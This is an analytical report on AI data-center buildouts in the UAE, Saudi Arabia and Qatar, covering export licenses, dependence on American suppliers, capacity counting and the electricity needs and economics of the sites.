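# Gulf AI Computing Power and Dependence Between States: How to Judge Who Relies on Whom

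## Gulf computing power and how it ties states together

The Arab monarchies of the Gulf are spending oil and gas income on large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia lead, Qatar follows at some distance, and Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman have smaller plans. The Gulf states supply the land, the electricity and much of the money. American companies supply the most advanced chips, most of the cloud services and the strongest AI models, and Chinese companies are the main alternative. A new data center therefore ties the host state to a foreign supplier. It also ties the supplier to the host, because the supplier might not easily replace the customers, equipment and electricity it has there.

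The biggest of these projects is a campus in Abu Dhabi, in the UAE, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW) of power, and it is the usual measure of a large AI site because electricity limits how many chips the site can run. Five gigawatts is roughly what New York City uses, according to *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, a January 2026 analysis by Ilan Zalayat of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS). The partners in the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, are the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, OpenAI (the American maker of ChatGPT), Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

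### What an AI data center does

An AI data center is a warehouse of computers that run on AI chips, which are processors for AI work such as Nvidia's GB300. It also houses the equipment that powers and cools the computers. The industry calls their processing power "compute", and a company can use it to train or run AI models.

Engineers train a language model by having a program predict the next piece of a text, compare its guess with the real text, and adjust billions of internal numbers to make the next guess slightly better. The program repeats this for weeks or months across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips have to be fast and close together. This is why Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, calls compute hierarchical, meaning that a country may own many chips and still be unable to train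 a leading model. The trained model is a file that its maker can copy and install elsewhere.

Running a finished model, called inference, is less demanding than training it. A user's question occupies some chips for a few seconds, and any site with a copy of the model can answer it, though a nearby site answers a little faster.

A state that loses training capacity gets its next model late, but if it loses inference capacity, the ministries and banks that rely on the model stop getting answers the same day. The public case for the Abu Dhabi campus rests mostly on inference. The US Department of Commerce's press release for the campus, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), puts nearly half of the world's population within 3,200 km of the UAE. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, speaks of about four billion potential users, according to The National's *UAE has opportunity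 to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026).

### The chain from power plant to user

Several links connect a power plant to a person typing a question to an AI model, and each may have a different owner. The first is electricity, along with the substations and lines that carry it to the site. The next are the buildings with their cooling, and the chips inside them. A cloud service, meaning the software and staff that let customers rent the chips, makes the hardware usable. The operator is the company that runs the computers, and it may not own the building. The tenant is the company or government that rents the computing power. The model runs on top of the cloud service, and the user usually sees only the model.

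The chain also includes cables and remote access. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, told a conference in November 2026 that protection has to cover substations, cable routes, undersea links and every vendor with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). If a technician abroad can log in to a machine in Abu Dhabi, that access is a foreign link even though the machine is in the UAE.

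Chips cost far more per megawatt than the grid infrastructure that powers them, and Saudi Arabia has to import the chips. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* describes two loans that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, took from the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund in late 2026. One, of up to SR1.1 billion (about $290 million), pays for chips that draw around 25 MW. The other, of up to SR1.4 billion (about $370 million), pays for substations, transmission and grid connections with room for up to 1 GW of computing. That is about $12 million per megawatt for the chips and under $0.4 million per megawatt for the grid infrastructure if Humain uses its full capacity. The comparison is rough because the loans may not cover the full costs.

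A deal that Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, signed on November 2, 2026 shows how a state can control part of its AI supply chain and depend on foreign companies for the rest. ADNOC will use OpenAI's models to plan oil fields and estimate the value of each barrel still in the ground. G42 runs the models on computers inside the UAE, according to The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*. The site and the operator are therefore Emirati, but the models are OpenAI's and the chips come from abroad. Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026) carried a statement in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "sovereign infrastructure". That term is fair for the location of the computers, but it describes the whole supply chain poorly.

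ADNOC also has its own model, ENERGYai, which it developed with the Abu Dhabi company AIQ and which was trained on more than 50 years of company data, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*. If OpenAI withdrew, ADNOC would presumably keep ENERGYai but would lose the ChatGPT accounts of more than 40,000 employees and the layer meant to connect decisions across the company.

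### The companies and the funds behind them

In the UAE, much of the chain runs through G42, a company founded in 2018 with close ties to the state. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, oversees both AI development and the intelligence services. Within G42, Khazna Data Centers constructs the buildings and Core42 sells cloud services and compute. They planned to divide the work the same way at a proposed site in Greece, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's G42 plans AI factory in Greece as UAE-Greece ties deepen* (2026).

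MGX is the investor of the group. G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, launched it in 2024. That year it joined Microsoft and the American asset manager BlackRock in a fund that seeks $30 billion in equity and, with borrowing, up to $100 billion of investment, according to Observer's *A.I. Needs Power, Land and Data Centers* (2026). Warner's *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (2026) reports that MGX has also looked beyond the Gulf for sites in Asia.

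Saudi Arabia has put most of the AI chain into one company, Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain builds data centers, sells cloud services and makes an Arabic language model, ALLaM. On November 1, 2026, PIF announced the close of a deal that leaves it with 51 percent of Humain and gives 49 percent to Aramco, the state oil company. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash this year, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia's AI Capabilities*. INSS believes Riyadh wants Humain to run the AI business from end to end, as Aramco did with oil.

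Qatar came later, with a national AI company called QAI (also written Qai) that appeared in December 2025 together with a $20 billion venture with the asset manager Brookfield. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), backs QAI. At home, QAI is installing chips with the data center company MEEZA, as Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported. Some of the money is going to Britain, where QAI and Brookfield have agreed to put £2.5 billion into a data center at the Drax power station. According to EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026), Drax is attractive because it already has a grid connection, while other British projects may wait into the 2030s for one. The stake earns Qatar income but does not give it any compute on its own soil.

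Soliman describes the narrower roles that the other three monarchies have picked. Kuwait has no national AI company, but its sovereign fund joined MGX's partnership with BlackRock and Microsoft in June 2025, and Microsoft intends to open a cloud region there. Bahrain has hosted Amazon's cloud since 2019, and its July 2025 civil nuclear agreement with Washington may one day supply power for AI. Oman is spending on chip design, chip packaging and silicon rather than competing to build giant sites.

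### Why rulers want a successor to oil

For decades the Gulf monarchies and Washington had an informal understanding that the Gulf would supply oil and invest much of the earnings in America, and the United States would protect the monarchies. The understanding held in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. But in 2019 the United States did not strike back after an attack on oil facilities in eastern Saudi Arabia that Washington blamed on Iran. According to INSS, this was when Gulf rulers understood that their oil no longer guaranteed them protection.

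Money matters at least as much. Gulf governments collect little tax and use energy income to pay for public jobs and subsidies, and in return citizens accept little say in politics. A ruler who expects demand for oil and gas to fall needs either another source of income or a different arrangement with citizens. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, said, "Instead of exporting oil—we will export data." It is doubtful that data centers can fund a welfare state. Foreign suppliers take a large part of the spending, and INSS lists a shortage of skilled people and a possible investment bubble among the dangers. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that the governments have nevertheless kept building through the 2026 war with Iran.

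Gulf rulers also hope that data centers will restore the American protection that oil no longer secures. They reason that if American companies and their customers come to rely on computers in the Gulf, Washington will have to keep anyone from destroying them. Soliman, however, expects that the United States will be able to use Gulf compute without having to defend it, because operators can copy models and shift work to other sites. He calls the new relationship "compute-for-alignment," in which the Gulf states align with American technology and get no automatic military promise in return.

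These two accounts disagree about how easily OpenAI or Microsoft could move its work out of the Gulf. The easier that is, the weaker the Gulf's claim on American protection. Iran's strikes of March 2026 made the question urgent. They damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, according to Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*.

### What Washington wants

American officials want the Gulf to build on American technology before it builds on Chinese technology. *Trump's Mideast visit opens floodgate of AI deals led by Nvidia*, by Shepard, Hawkins and King, quotes a May 2025 post in which David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the country that assembles its network of partners fastest will win. The terms of the Abu Dhabi campus follow from this aim. As Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the agreement, American companies are to run the data centers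 and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. G42 is also to invest in the United States.

American companies want the Gulf's electricity. Data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity, according to a December 2024 estimate, and could use as much as 12 percent by 2028. Gulf News' *ADNOC partners with OpenAI and G42 to revolutionize energy sector with AI* (2026) reported that Altman, asked in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 for the biggest challenge, pointed to energy. Xiao says his American partners come because "we are able to deliver now".

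Gulf rulers have also promised President Trump more than $3 trillion of investment in the United States. INSS estimates that the three richest Gulf monarchies hold roughly $3.5 trillion in sovereign wealth, so the promise is not a reliable guide to what they will spend.

### From chip limits to the May 2025 visit

American chip policy toward the region shifted from suspicion to support in under two years. The suspicion came from G42's dealings with China. According to INSS, the United States discovered in 2022 that technology G42 had passed to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had helped China improve missiles that threaten American aircraft. G42 agreed to cut its ties with Huawei under American pressure.

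In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a US export license to send some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers, including some countries in the Middle East. An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named recipient. Nvidia did not specify the countries (The Jakarta Post, *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia, AMD*, 2023). According to press accounts gathered in Lin's *Nvidia filing shows US extends AI chip ban beyond China and Russia*, the aim was to stop dealers from reselling the chips to China.

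President Biden's administration went further in January 2025 with a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips. Nvidia and several American allies opposed it. On May 13, 2025, as Trump began his visit to the Gulf, his administration moved to rescind the rule in favor of deals with individual countries. Nvidia promised Humain several hundred thousand advanced chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Two days later, Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

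The two governments were also discussing up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there, according to people Shepard and colleagues interviewed. On those numbers, American companies would own most of the AI chips in the UAE. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House of Representatives' China committee, still wanted safeguards in place before any further agreement.

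### Dependence, leverage, exit option and bloc

A state's dependence on a supplier is what it would lose if the supplier stopped, after using whatever substitutes it could find in time. A state that buys all its chips from one company is not very dependent on it if another company could deliver equivalents within weeks. But if a state's hospitals run on chips from one company, it may be dependent on that company even if those are only a tenth of the chips it buys.

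A state's exit option is the best alternative supplier or arrangement it could realistically turn to, taking into account the cost and delay of switching. For ADNOC, it might be running an open-weight model on the same G42 computers. Anyone can download and run such a model without its maker's consent.

Leverage is the ability to extract concessions because the other side would lose more from a break. A state that depends on another can still have leverage. The UAE needs Nvidia's chips, but if OpenAI couldn't soon find a gigawatt of data center capacity elsewhere, the UAE could ask for concessions in return.

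A bloc is a group of states with shared suppliers and common rules that deny some benefit to outsiders. The European Union's single market fits this definition, but a group of countries that merely buy from Nvidia does not.

Someone who has to judge a Gulf arrangement can work in this order:

1. Count the chips and megawatts that work today, apart from those that companies have announced, and check that the power for them exists.
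2. Read the terms of the American export permission, above all the conditions on which Washington can withdraw it.
3. Find the operators, and then the owners behind them. A building with an American operator gives the host state much less control than one that Core42 runs.
4. Test the cut-offs: who could stop the models, how quickly, and what would go on working.
5. Price the alternative. Chinese chips and models have a cost in money and performance, and possibly in lost access to American ones.
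6. Test the arrangement against war, since a missile can end a service that no supplier wants to stop.
7. Compare the losses of both sides. Before this step, talk of leverage is guesswork.
8. Follow the customers into third countries that may come to rely on Gulf sites.
9. Decide on the bloc, by looking for common rules and for a benefit that outsiders cannot get. If either is missing, the Gulf states have separate bargains with the same supplier.

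## Counting the capacity that exists and the power behind it

Articles about Gulf data centers mix plans, building sites, export approvals and working machines, so the same project can appear as 5 GW in one report and 200 MW in the next. A table with five columns separates these stages into announced, under construction, chips licensed, chips delivered, and powered on. Each figure goes in the furthest column the evidence supports, with the date of that evidence.

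Each column needs its own kind of proof. A speech or press release is enough for "announced". For "under construction", somebody should have seen the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses satellite images and building permits for this (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also warns against relying on company publications alone. But satellite images show roofs and cooling units, not whether there are chips inside. The proof for "chips licensed" is a US government record. For "chips delivered", an analyst usually has only the word of the buyer or an official, because shipments to a named customer are seldom public. A site belongs under "powered on" when a customer is running work on it, or at least when the operator gives a date when the machines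 started.

The most common mistake is to count approved chips as delivered. In November 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives released export records listing approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Adding those chips to China's stock would count hardware that no record shows arriving.

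The same mistake is easy to make with Qatar. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes the Qatari part as an order. The document behind it, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), says only that the department "has agreed to authorize" exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. After such an agreement, the department still has to issue the authorization, and the chips still have to be ordered, paid for and shipped.

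### Turning chips into megawatts

Licenses specify numbers of chips, while builders report capacity in megawatts, so comparing them requires a figure for power per chip. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips. One rack draws about 140 kilowatts (kW), a figure that IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) attributes to the market research firm TrendForce. That works out to about 1.9 kW per chip, including its share of the power used by the rack's other equipment.

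The building needs more power than the computers do, mostly for cooling. Engineers express the extra as the power overhead (PUE), which is the site's total power divided by the power its computers use. New sites in the UAE have a design value of about 1.18, or 18 percent extra. For the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for the UAE in 2025, the sum is:

- 35,000 chips ÷ 72 per rack = 486 racks
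- 486 racks × 140 kW = 68 MW for the computers
- 68 MW × 1.18 = 80 MW for the whole site

The 300,000 chips in the Qatari agreement would fill about 4,170 racks. Those draw 583 MW, or about 690 MW with cooling.

These results are uncertain because they rely on an overhead of 1.18, which is a design value, and the Abu Dhabi campus has not yet run through an August. The Emirati telecom company du runs its data centers at an overhead of 1.4 to 1.6 at full load, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). At that overhead, the 35,000 chips would need 95 to 109 MW. The campus may well do better than du, since its designers can plan the cooling around one kind of rack.

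The power needed also depends on the kind of chip. Humain is buying about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 14 MW of capacity and about 21,000 of the next generation, Vera Rubin, for 70 MW, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). That is 2.3 kW per B300 and 3.3 kW per Rubin. The B300 figure is close to the 2.3 kW calculated for the GB300 with cooling, which gives some support to the 140 kW figure. Qatar may need more power per chip than this, because its permission runs through 2028 and much of what it buys may be the newer hardware. At 3.3 kW each, 300,000 chips would need about 1 GW.

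The amount of computing per megawatt also varies. Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that could do the same work. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page updated on November 23, 2026, puts the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE at 253,000 H100-equivalents and the full gigawatt at 2,021,000. That averages about 1,270 per megawatt for the first 200 MW and 2,020 for the full site, presumably because the later buildings will get better chips. H100-equivalents are therefore the better unit for comparing two countries' computing, while megawatts are useful for checking whether the power exists.

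### The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi campus is to cover about 26 square kilometers. Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt, and the partners plan to start by switching on 200 MW of it. Andrea Zanon, an adviser who writes on the subject for The National, notes that people often confuse the campus with Stargate UAE and that everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned.

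Published reports contain the same confusion. Zawya (2026) reported that the first phase of the campus would have 500 MW and open before the end of the year, while the companies and most other reports give 200 MW. Reports mix up the costs in the same way. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt, while The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* gives "more than $30 billion" for all five gigawatts. A newswire press release on IT Business Net gives up to $10 billion for one gigawatt, which sounds more like the price of the first 200 MW. Epoch estimates $7.6 billion for those 200 MW and $37.9 billion for the gigawatt. A reader can catch such errors by dividing the cost by the capacity. The Epoch and Reuters figures work out to between $30 million and $38 million per megawatt,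 while $30 billion for the whole campus would be $6 million per megawatt, about half of what Humain's lenders are paying for chips alone.

The amount under construction depends on how strictly one counts. Reuters treats the whole gigawatt as one project on which work began in 2025. According to Epoch's reading of satellite images, land clearing for two 100 MW buildings began in June 2025, and by November 16, 2025 both were partly built, with no clear sign of any others. A strict count would therefore put 200 MW under construction. The November image is now more than a year old, so other buildings may have been started since.

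The license column was easier to fill in 2025, when the UAE had permission for up to 35,000 chips. That is a little over a third of the roughly 100,000 GB300s that the first 200 MW alone require. In July 2026 the Trump administration gave G42, Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE access to advanced chips without export licenses, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). This license-free status means the listed recipients don't have to apply for each shipment, though it has conditions and an end date. The column is now harder to fill because a count of licenses no longer shows how many chips the UAE may receive.

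The best evidence on deliveries is a speech that Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, gave on May 9, 2026. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reported his announcement that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way. He gave no number, and later reports don't include one either. An August headline, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), concerns a different Abu Dhabi company, and "deploys" can mean installed, ordered or merely planned. The same expansion includes a data center in the United States, so some of those chips may never go to Abu Dhabi. If all of them were GB300s in the UAE, they would need about 37 MW.

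The last column lists Stargate UAE at 0 MW, Epoch's figure for November 23, 2026. Epoch projected that the first two buildings would be operating by December 1. Khazna had told Bloomberg in the autumn that the first 200 MW would come in the fourth quarter, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described that phase as almost finished. By early December, there was no public report that the site had started operating. Epoch has no recent picture of the site, however, and could have missed a quiet start. Its projection relies on a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman. In November 2025 the Stargate buildings in Abu Dhabi looked three to six months behind that one but were moving faster. The Ajman building has itself been delayed by more than a year, to December 2026.

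In May, Al Otaiba expected the 200 MW "very soon". In September, Reuters reported that it was due "this year", and in October Khazna said the fourth quarter. Nobody has missed a published deadline yet, but articles keep repeating such dates after they pass. Recording each new date alongside the old ones helps show when a project is repeatedly delayed.

The remaining 800 MW would take eight more 100 MW buildings. Epoch calculated that if they had all been started in December 2025 and each taken a year and a half, the gigawatt would be complete by the third quarter of 2027. Builders usually stagger such work over several months, so Epoch's median estimate is January 2028. The chips could be a tighter limit than the buildings. A gigawatt of GB300 racks holds about 514,000 chips, and Epoch interprets the reported export agreements as allowing G42, Oracle, or the two together to acquire 100,000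 top Nvidia chips a year. At that pace, filling the gigawatt would take five years, or about three with Rubin chips, which each draw more power. A 2028 finish therefore depends on the license-free status or on American tenants with their own permissions.

The UAE has some AI computing even though Stargate's figure is zero. Du told Khaleej Times about a working cluster of more than 13 MW that uses B300 chips, and its site at Dubai Silicon Oasis houses a 5.1 MW cluster with around 4,000 chips. Du's planned AI Park in Dubai has a headline figure of up to 1 GW, to be built over five years, and that figure belongs in the first column.

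### Saudi Arabia and Qatar in the same columns

Saudi Arabia has the better official statistics. *Saudi Arabia Ranks Second Globally in Data Center Market Attractiveness* (2026), a May statement from the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, gave an operating capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter, up from 440 MW in 2025 and 68 MW in 2021. The ministry was still using the first-quarter figure in August, in *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026), and it is now well out of date. The larger problem is that the figure covers more than 60 data centers of every kind, including those that host banks and government websites, so it is unknown how much of the 467 MW supplies AI chips.

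Humain's goals are far above that. The company wants 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, and S&P Global puts its planned sites near Riyadh and Dammam at 6.6 GW. The nearest target, 1.7 GW in 2027, is the easiest to test. It is almost four times the combined capacity of all the kingdom's data centers in early 2026. With cooling included, 1.7 GW would power about 740,000 GB300 chips, but the kingdom's 2025 approval was for up to 35,000. Humain may mean buildings with a power connection, ready for tenants to install their own hardware. Those would be a real asset, but they would count as "under construction" rather than "powered on."

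The committed purchases are much smaller. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW are for an unnamed American customer. Only the 14 MW of B300s for Humain's own cloud were due in the fourth quarter of 2026, and the other 70 MW start in mid-2027. At Oxagon, an industrial zone in the Neom development on the Red Sea, construction began only in September 2026 on 100 MW of a 360 MW first phase. The cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement to take up to half of those 100 MW, beginning in late 2027.

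The 500 MW project with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is still at an early stage. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that Musk announced it beside Nvidia's chief executive at an investment forum in Washington. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* calls it a framework agreement, which records what both sides intend and usually leaves the price, site and schedule to later contracts. Humain may already include xAI's 500 MW in its own 6 GW, so adding the two to estimate Saudi capacity could count the same buildings twice.

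Another Saudi project shows why the purpose of a site matters. The government has broken ground in Riyadh on Hexagon, a 480 MW data center that the Saudi data and AI authority will operate, according to Ratopati's *Saudi Arabia breaks ground on 480 MW government data center*. Hexagon is larger than the whole national fleet of early 2026, but it is meant to keep the state's online services running, and very little of that may need AI chips.

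Qatar has far more capacity in licenses than in any other category. Of the 300,000 chips licensed, up to 100,000 are for QAI and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The press release doesn't give a site, a power capacity or a date for the first shipment. Qatar has permission for over eight times as many chips as the UAE's 2025 approval covered, but far less visible construction than the UAE.

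| Project | Announced | Under construction | Chips licensed | Chips delivered | Powered on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | 200 MW seen by satellite (Nov. 2025); 1 GW by the partners' account | Up to 35,000 in 2025; license-free status since July 2026 | First batch by May 2026, number not public | 0 MW (Nov. 23, 2026) |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain's own program | More than 6 GW by 2034 | 100 MW at Oxagon | Up to 35,000 for the kingdom in 2025 | Number not public | Number not public |
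| Saudi Arabia: 84 MW Nvidia purchase | 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | 14 MW due in late 2026 | Within the kingdom's approvals | None reported | None reported |
| Saudi Arabia: xAI plan | 500 MW | None reported | None specific to it | None reported | None reported |
| Qatar | No megawatt figure | None reported | Up to 300,000 through 2028, agreed in Nov. 2026 | Number not public | Number not public |

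Capacity that has been powered on can also go offline. The March 2026 strikes damaged Amazon sites in the UAE that had been running, and the company had still not restored all of its services there by September.

### A year of electricity

Megawatts measure how fast a site draws energy, but a utility also has to plan for how much the site will use over a year, which is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt of computers running constantly at full load uses 8.76 TWh, and a factor of 1.18 for overhead raises this to 10.3 TWh. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that the UAE consumed about 173 TWh in 2025. Stargate UAE at full size would add 6 percent to that. All the data centers now in the country use about 3 TWh a year combined.

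The full campus would use about 52 TWh, or 30 percent of the 2025 total of 173 TWh. Zanon's article gives the share as "a quarter". He appears to have left out the cooling overhead, which explains the whole difference, since five times 8.76 TWh is 25 percent of 173 TWh.

Both figures are upper limits, because chips wait for data, fail or sit idle between jobs, and demand falls at night. IT Business Net calculates that a gigawatt would use 7.2 TWh at 70 percent load and 5.2 TWh at 50 percent. It wrongly says the lower figure exceeds Wood Mackenzie's 2030 forecast for all Emirati data centers, which is just over 6 TWh. But the country's existing centers already use 3 TWh, and adding 5.2 TWh would bring the total well above the forecast. The forecast leaves room for about 3 TWh of growth, which is what some 290 MW of computers would use at full load, so it covers the first 200 MW and little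 else. According to IT Business Net, Wood Mackenzie based the forecast on the kind of demand that banks, telecom companies and cloud providers have today. If so, it omits Stargate UAE and is not evidence that the project will fail, but anyone who uses it to plan power plants will build too few.

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a region's data center demand by its generating capacity to get a stress index. Above 0.25, a region may need dedicated transmission lines or extra plants for peak hours. The paper projects that in 2030 the index will be near 0.5 in Ireland and below 0.1 in Texas. Shares of annual energy are a rough stand-in for the index. Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, and today's data centers would together account for about 8 percent of Emirati electricity consumption. That is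 comfortably below 0.25 and an ordinary planning problem for a grid of this size. The full five gigawatts would change the grid, raising the share to 32 percent if national supply stays where it is, or about 24 percent if the UAE builds new supply to match the campus.

### Power plants for the campus

Two projects account for most of the new supply. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), which buys the emirate's power, have financed a $6.1 billion plant that pairs 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries. It should deliver 1 GW day and night from 2027.

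The panels and batteries are large enough to supply a steady gigawatt on most days in the desert. A steady gigawatt is 24 GWh a day, so the panels must produce the equivalent of about 4.6 hours at full output, plus a little to cover battery losses. For a few hours around noon, the panels feed the grid directly while charging the batteries. The batteries can then supply a gigawatt for 19 hours, which covers the evening, night and early morning. Gas plants have to fill in during a run of dusty or overcast days.

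The other project is a 1 GW gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra, which the state-controlled energy company TAQA is building with EWEC for $980 million, specifically to supply data centers. Zanon also counts Barakah, the UAE's nuclear plant, among the country's advantages. Barakah runs steadily and burns no gas, but its output already has users, so another plant has to replace any output that data centers take.

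Stargate UAE would need 1.18 GW of this supply at full load. The solar and gas plants together could cover that and leave about 0.8 GW, provided that other new demand doesn't use the solar power first. The full campus would need 5.9 GW, which leaves 3.9 GW with no committed source, or the output of about four more plants the size of the one at Al Dhafra. Zanon recommends that the government match each further phase with an equal amount of new generation. An analyst can apply the same rule by counting any phase without a financed power plant as "announced".

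The first 200 MW need about 236 MW including cooling, a little over 1 percent of the UAE's average load of just under 20 GW. The existing grid can probably carry that, so the buildings, the chips or the local connection are more likely to cause a delay than a shortage of power plants.

Averages, however, don't show the summer peak in demand. Air conditioning drives Gulf electricity use, so utilities keep plants for August that are partly idle in January. A data center runs day and night all year. In winter it can use the idle plants at little extra cost, but in August it needs power when air conditioning demand is highest, and its own cooling also uses the most power then. Solar farms stop generating after sunset, while the heat continues. The proper test for a site is therefore whether the grid can serve its full load on a hot night in August. Neither annual generation in TWh nor the country's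 solar capacity is enough to determine that.

For Saudi Arabia, the same arithmetic gives about 62 TWh a year for Humain's 6 GW, if that figure refers to the computers alone and they run at full load. This is more than the Abu Dhabi campus would use, but Saudi Arabia's power system is also larger. The most concrete evidence of supply is Humain's loan for grid connections, which would serve a sixth of the 6 GW goal. Humain does not yet have the computers that would use these connections, but building the connections well in advance makes sense because substations take years to build and chips lose value while idle.

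Qatar's 300,000 chips would use about 6 TWh of electricity a year at full load. That would be 3.5 percent of the UAE's consumption and a considerably larger share of Qatar's, because Qatar has a much smaller population and grid. Qatar is one of the world's biggest gas exporters, so fuel is unlikely to be the problem. It would still have to build the plants, lines and substations, and outsiders cannot check whether it has started until it names the sites.

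### Cheap power or quick power

Gulf governments often present cheap energy as the reason to build there. EnterpriseAM, for example, describes Saudi Arabia's pitch as using cheap power to export compute. One gigawatt of computers uses 10.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full load, so a price one cent lower per kilowatt-hour saves about $103 million a year.

That is small next to the cost of the site. On Epoch's estimate of $37.9 billion, and if one assumes that the equipment earns its money back over five years, the owners have to recover about $7.6 billion a year. One cent is worth 1.4 percent of that. What OpenAI or Oracle will pay for electricity in Abu Dhabi is not public, so the best one can do is try a range of gaps between the Gulf and an American site:

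| Gulf price advantage per kWh | Saving per year for 1 GW | Share of yearly capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $103 million | 1.4% |
| 3 cents | $310 million | 4% |
| 5 cents | $517 million | 7% |

Even a five-cent gap, which would be very large, changes the yearly bill by less than an ordinary error in the construction budget. Paul Bloch, a co-founder of the American data storage company DDN, told Semafor in May 2026 that a large build that had cost $100 million five months earlier now probably cost $200 million to $250 million. He sells equipment to such projects and spoke off the cuff, so the ratio is somewhat doubtful. But even if construction costs rose by only a tenth, a $37.9 billion site would cost $3.8 billion more, which is more than seven years of savings at five cents.

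Cheap power would, however, keep old chips profitable for longer. Electricity is a recurring cost, and a site whose chips have paid for themselves keeps running as long as its income exceeds its running costs. Cheap power also matters more to a company that sells inference at thin margins than to one racing to train a new model. But these advantages come years after the decision to build.

Waiting costs much more. If a finished gigawatt of capacity with its chips installed sat idle for lack of a power connection, the owners would lose about $630 million a month by the same five-year calculation. One month's loss equals the cost of paying six cents more per kilowatt-hour for a year. A careful company would not buy the chips before it had a date for the power, so in practice the loss would come from customers going to a rival or a new model coming out late. A tenant therefore has good reason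 to pay more for electricity that is available sooner.

The Gulf's claim is strongest on power. According to Zanon, about 2,300 GW of projects are waiting to connect to the US grid, and new AI campuses can wait years for power. Most of those projects are power plants and batteries, and developers abandon many of them, so the figure is a sign of how slowly the grid adds connections, not a count of waiting data centers. Zanon also cites a TrendForce estimate that by 2030 the world's data centers could need over 250 GW more than grids can supply. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power plants, the power lines and much of the demand together, and he thinks this coordination is harder for rivals to copy than the cheap energy.

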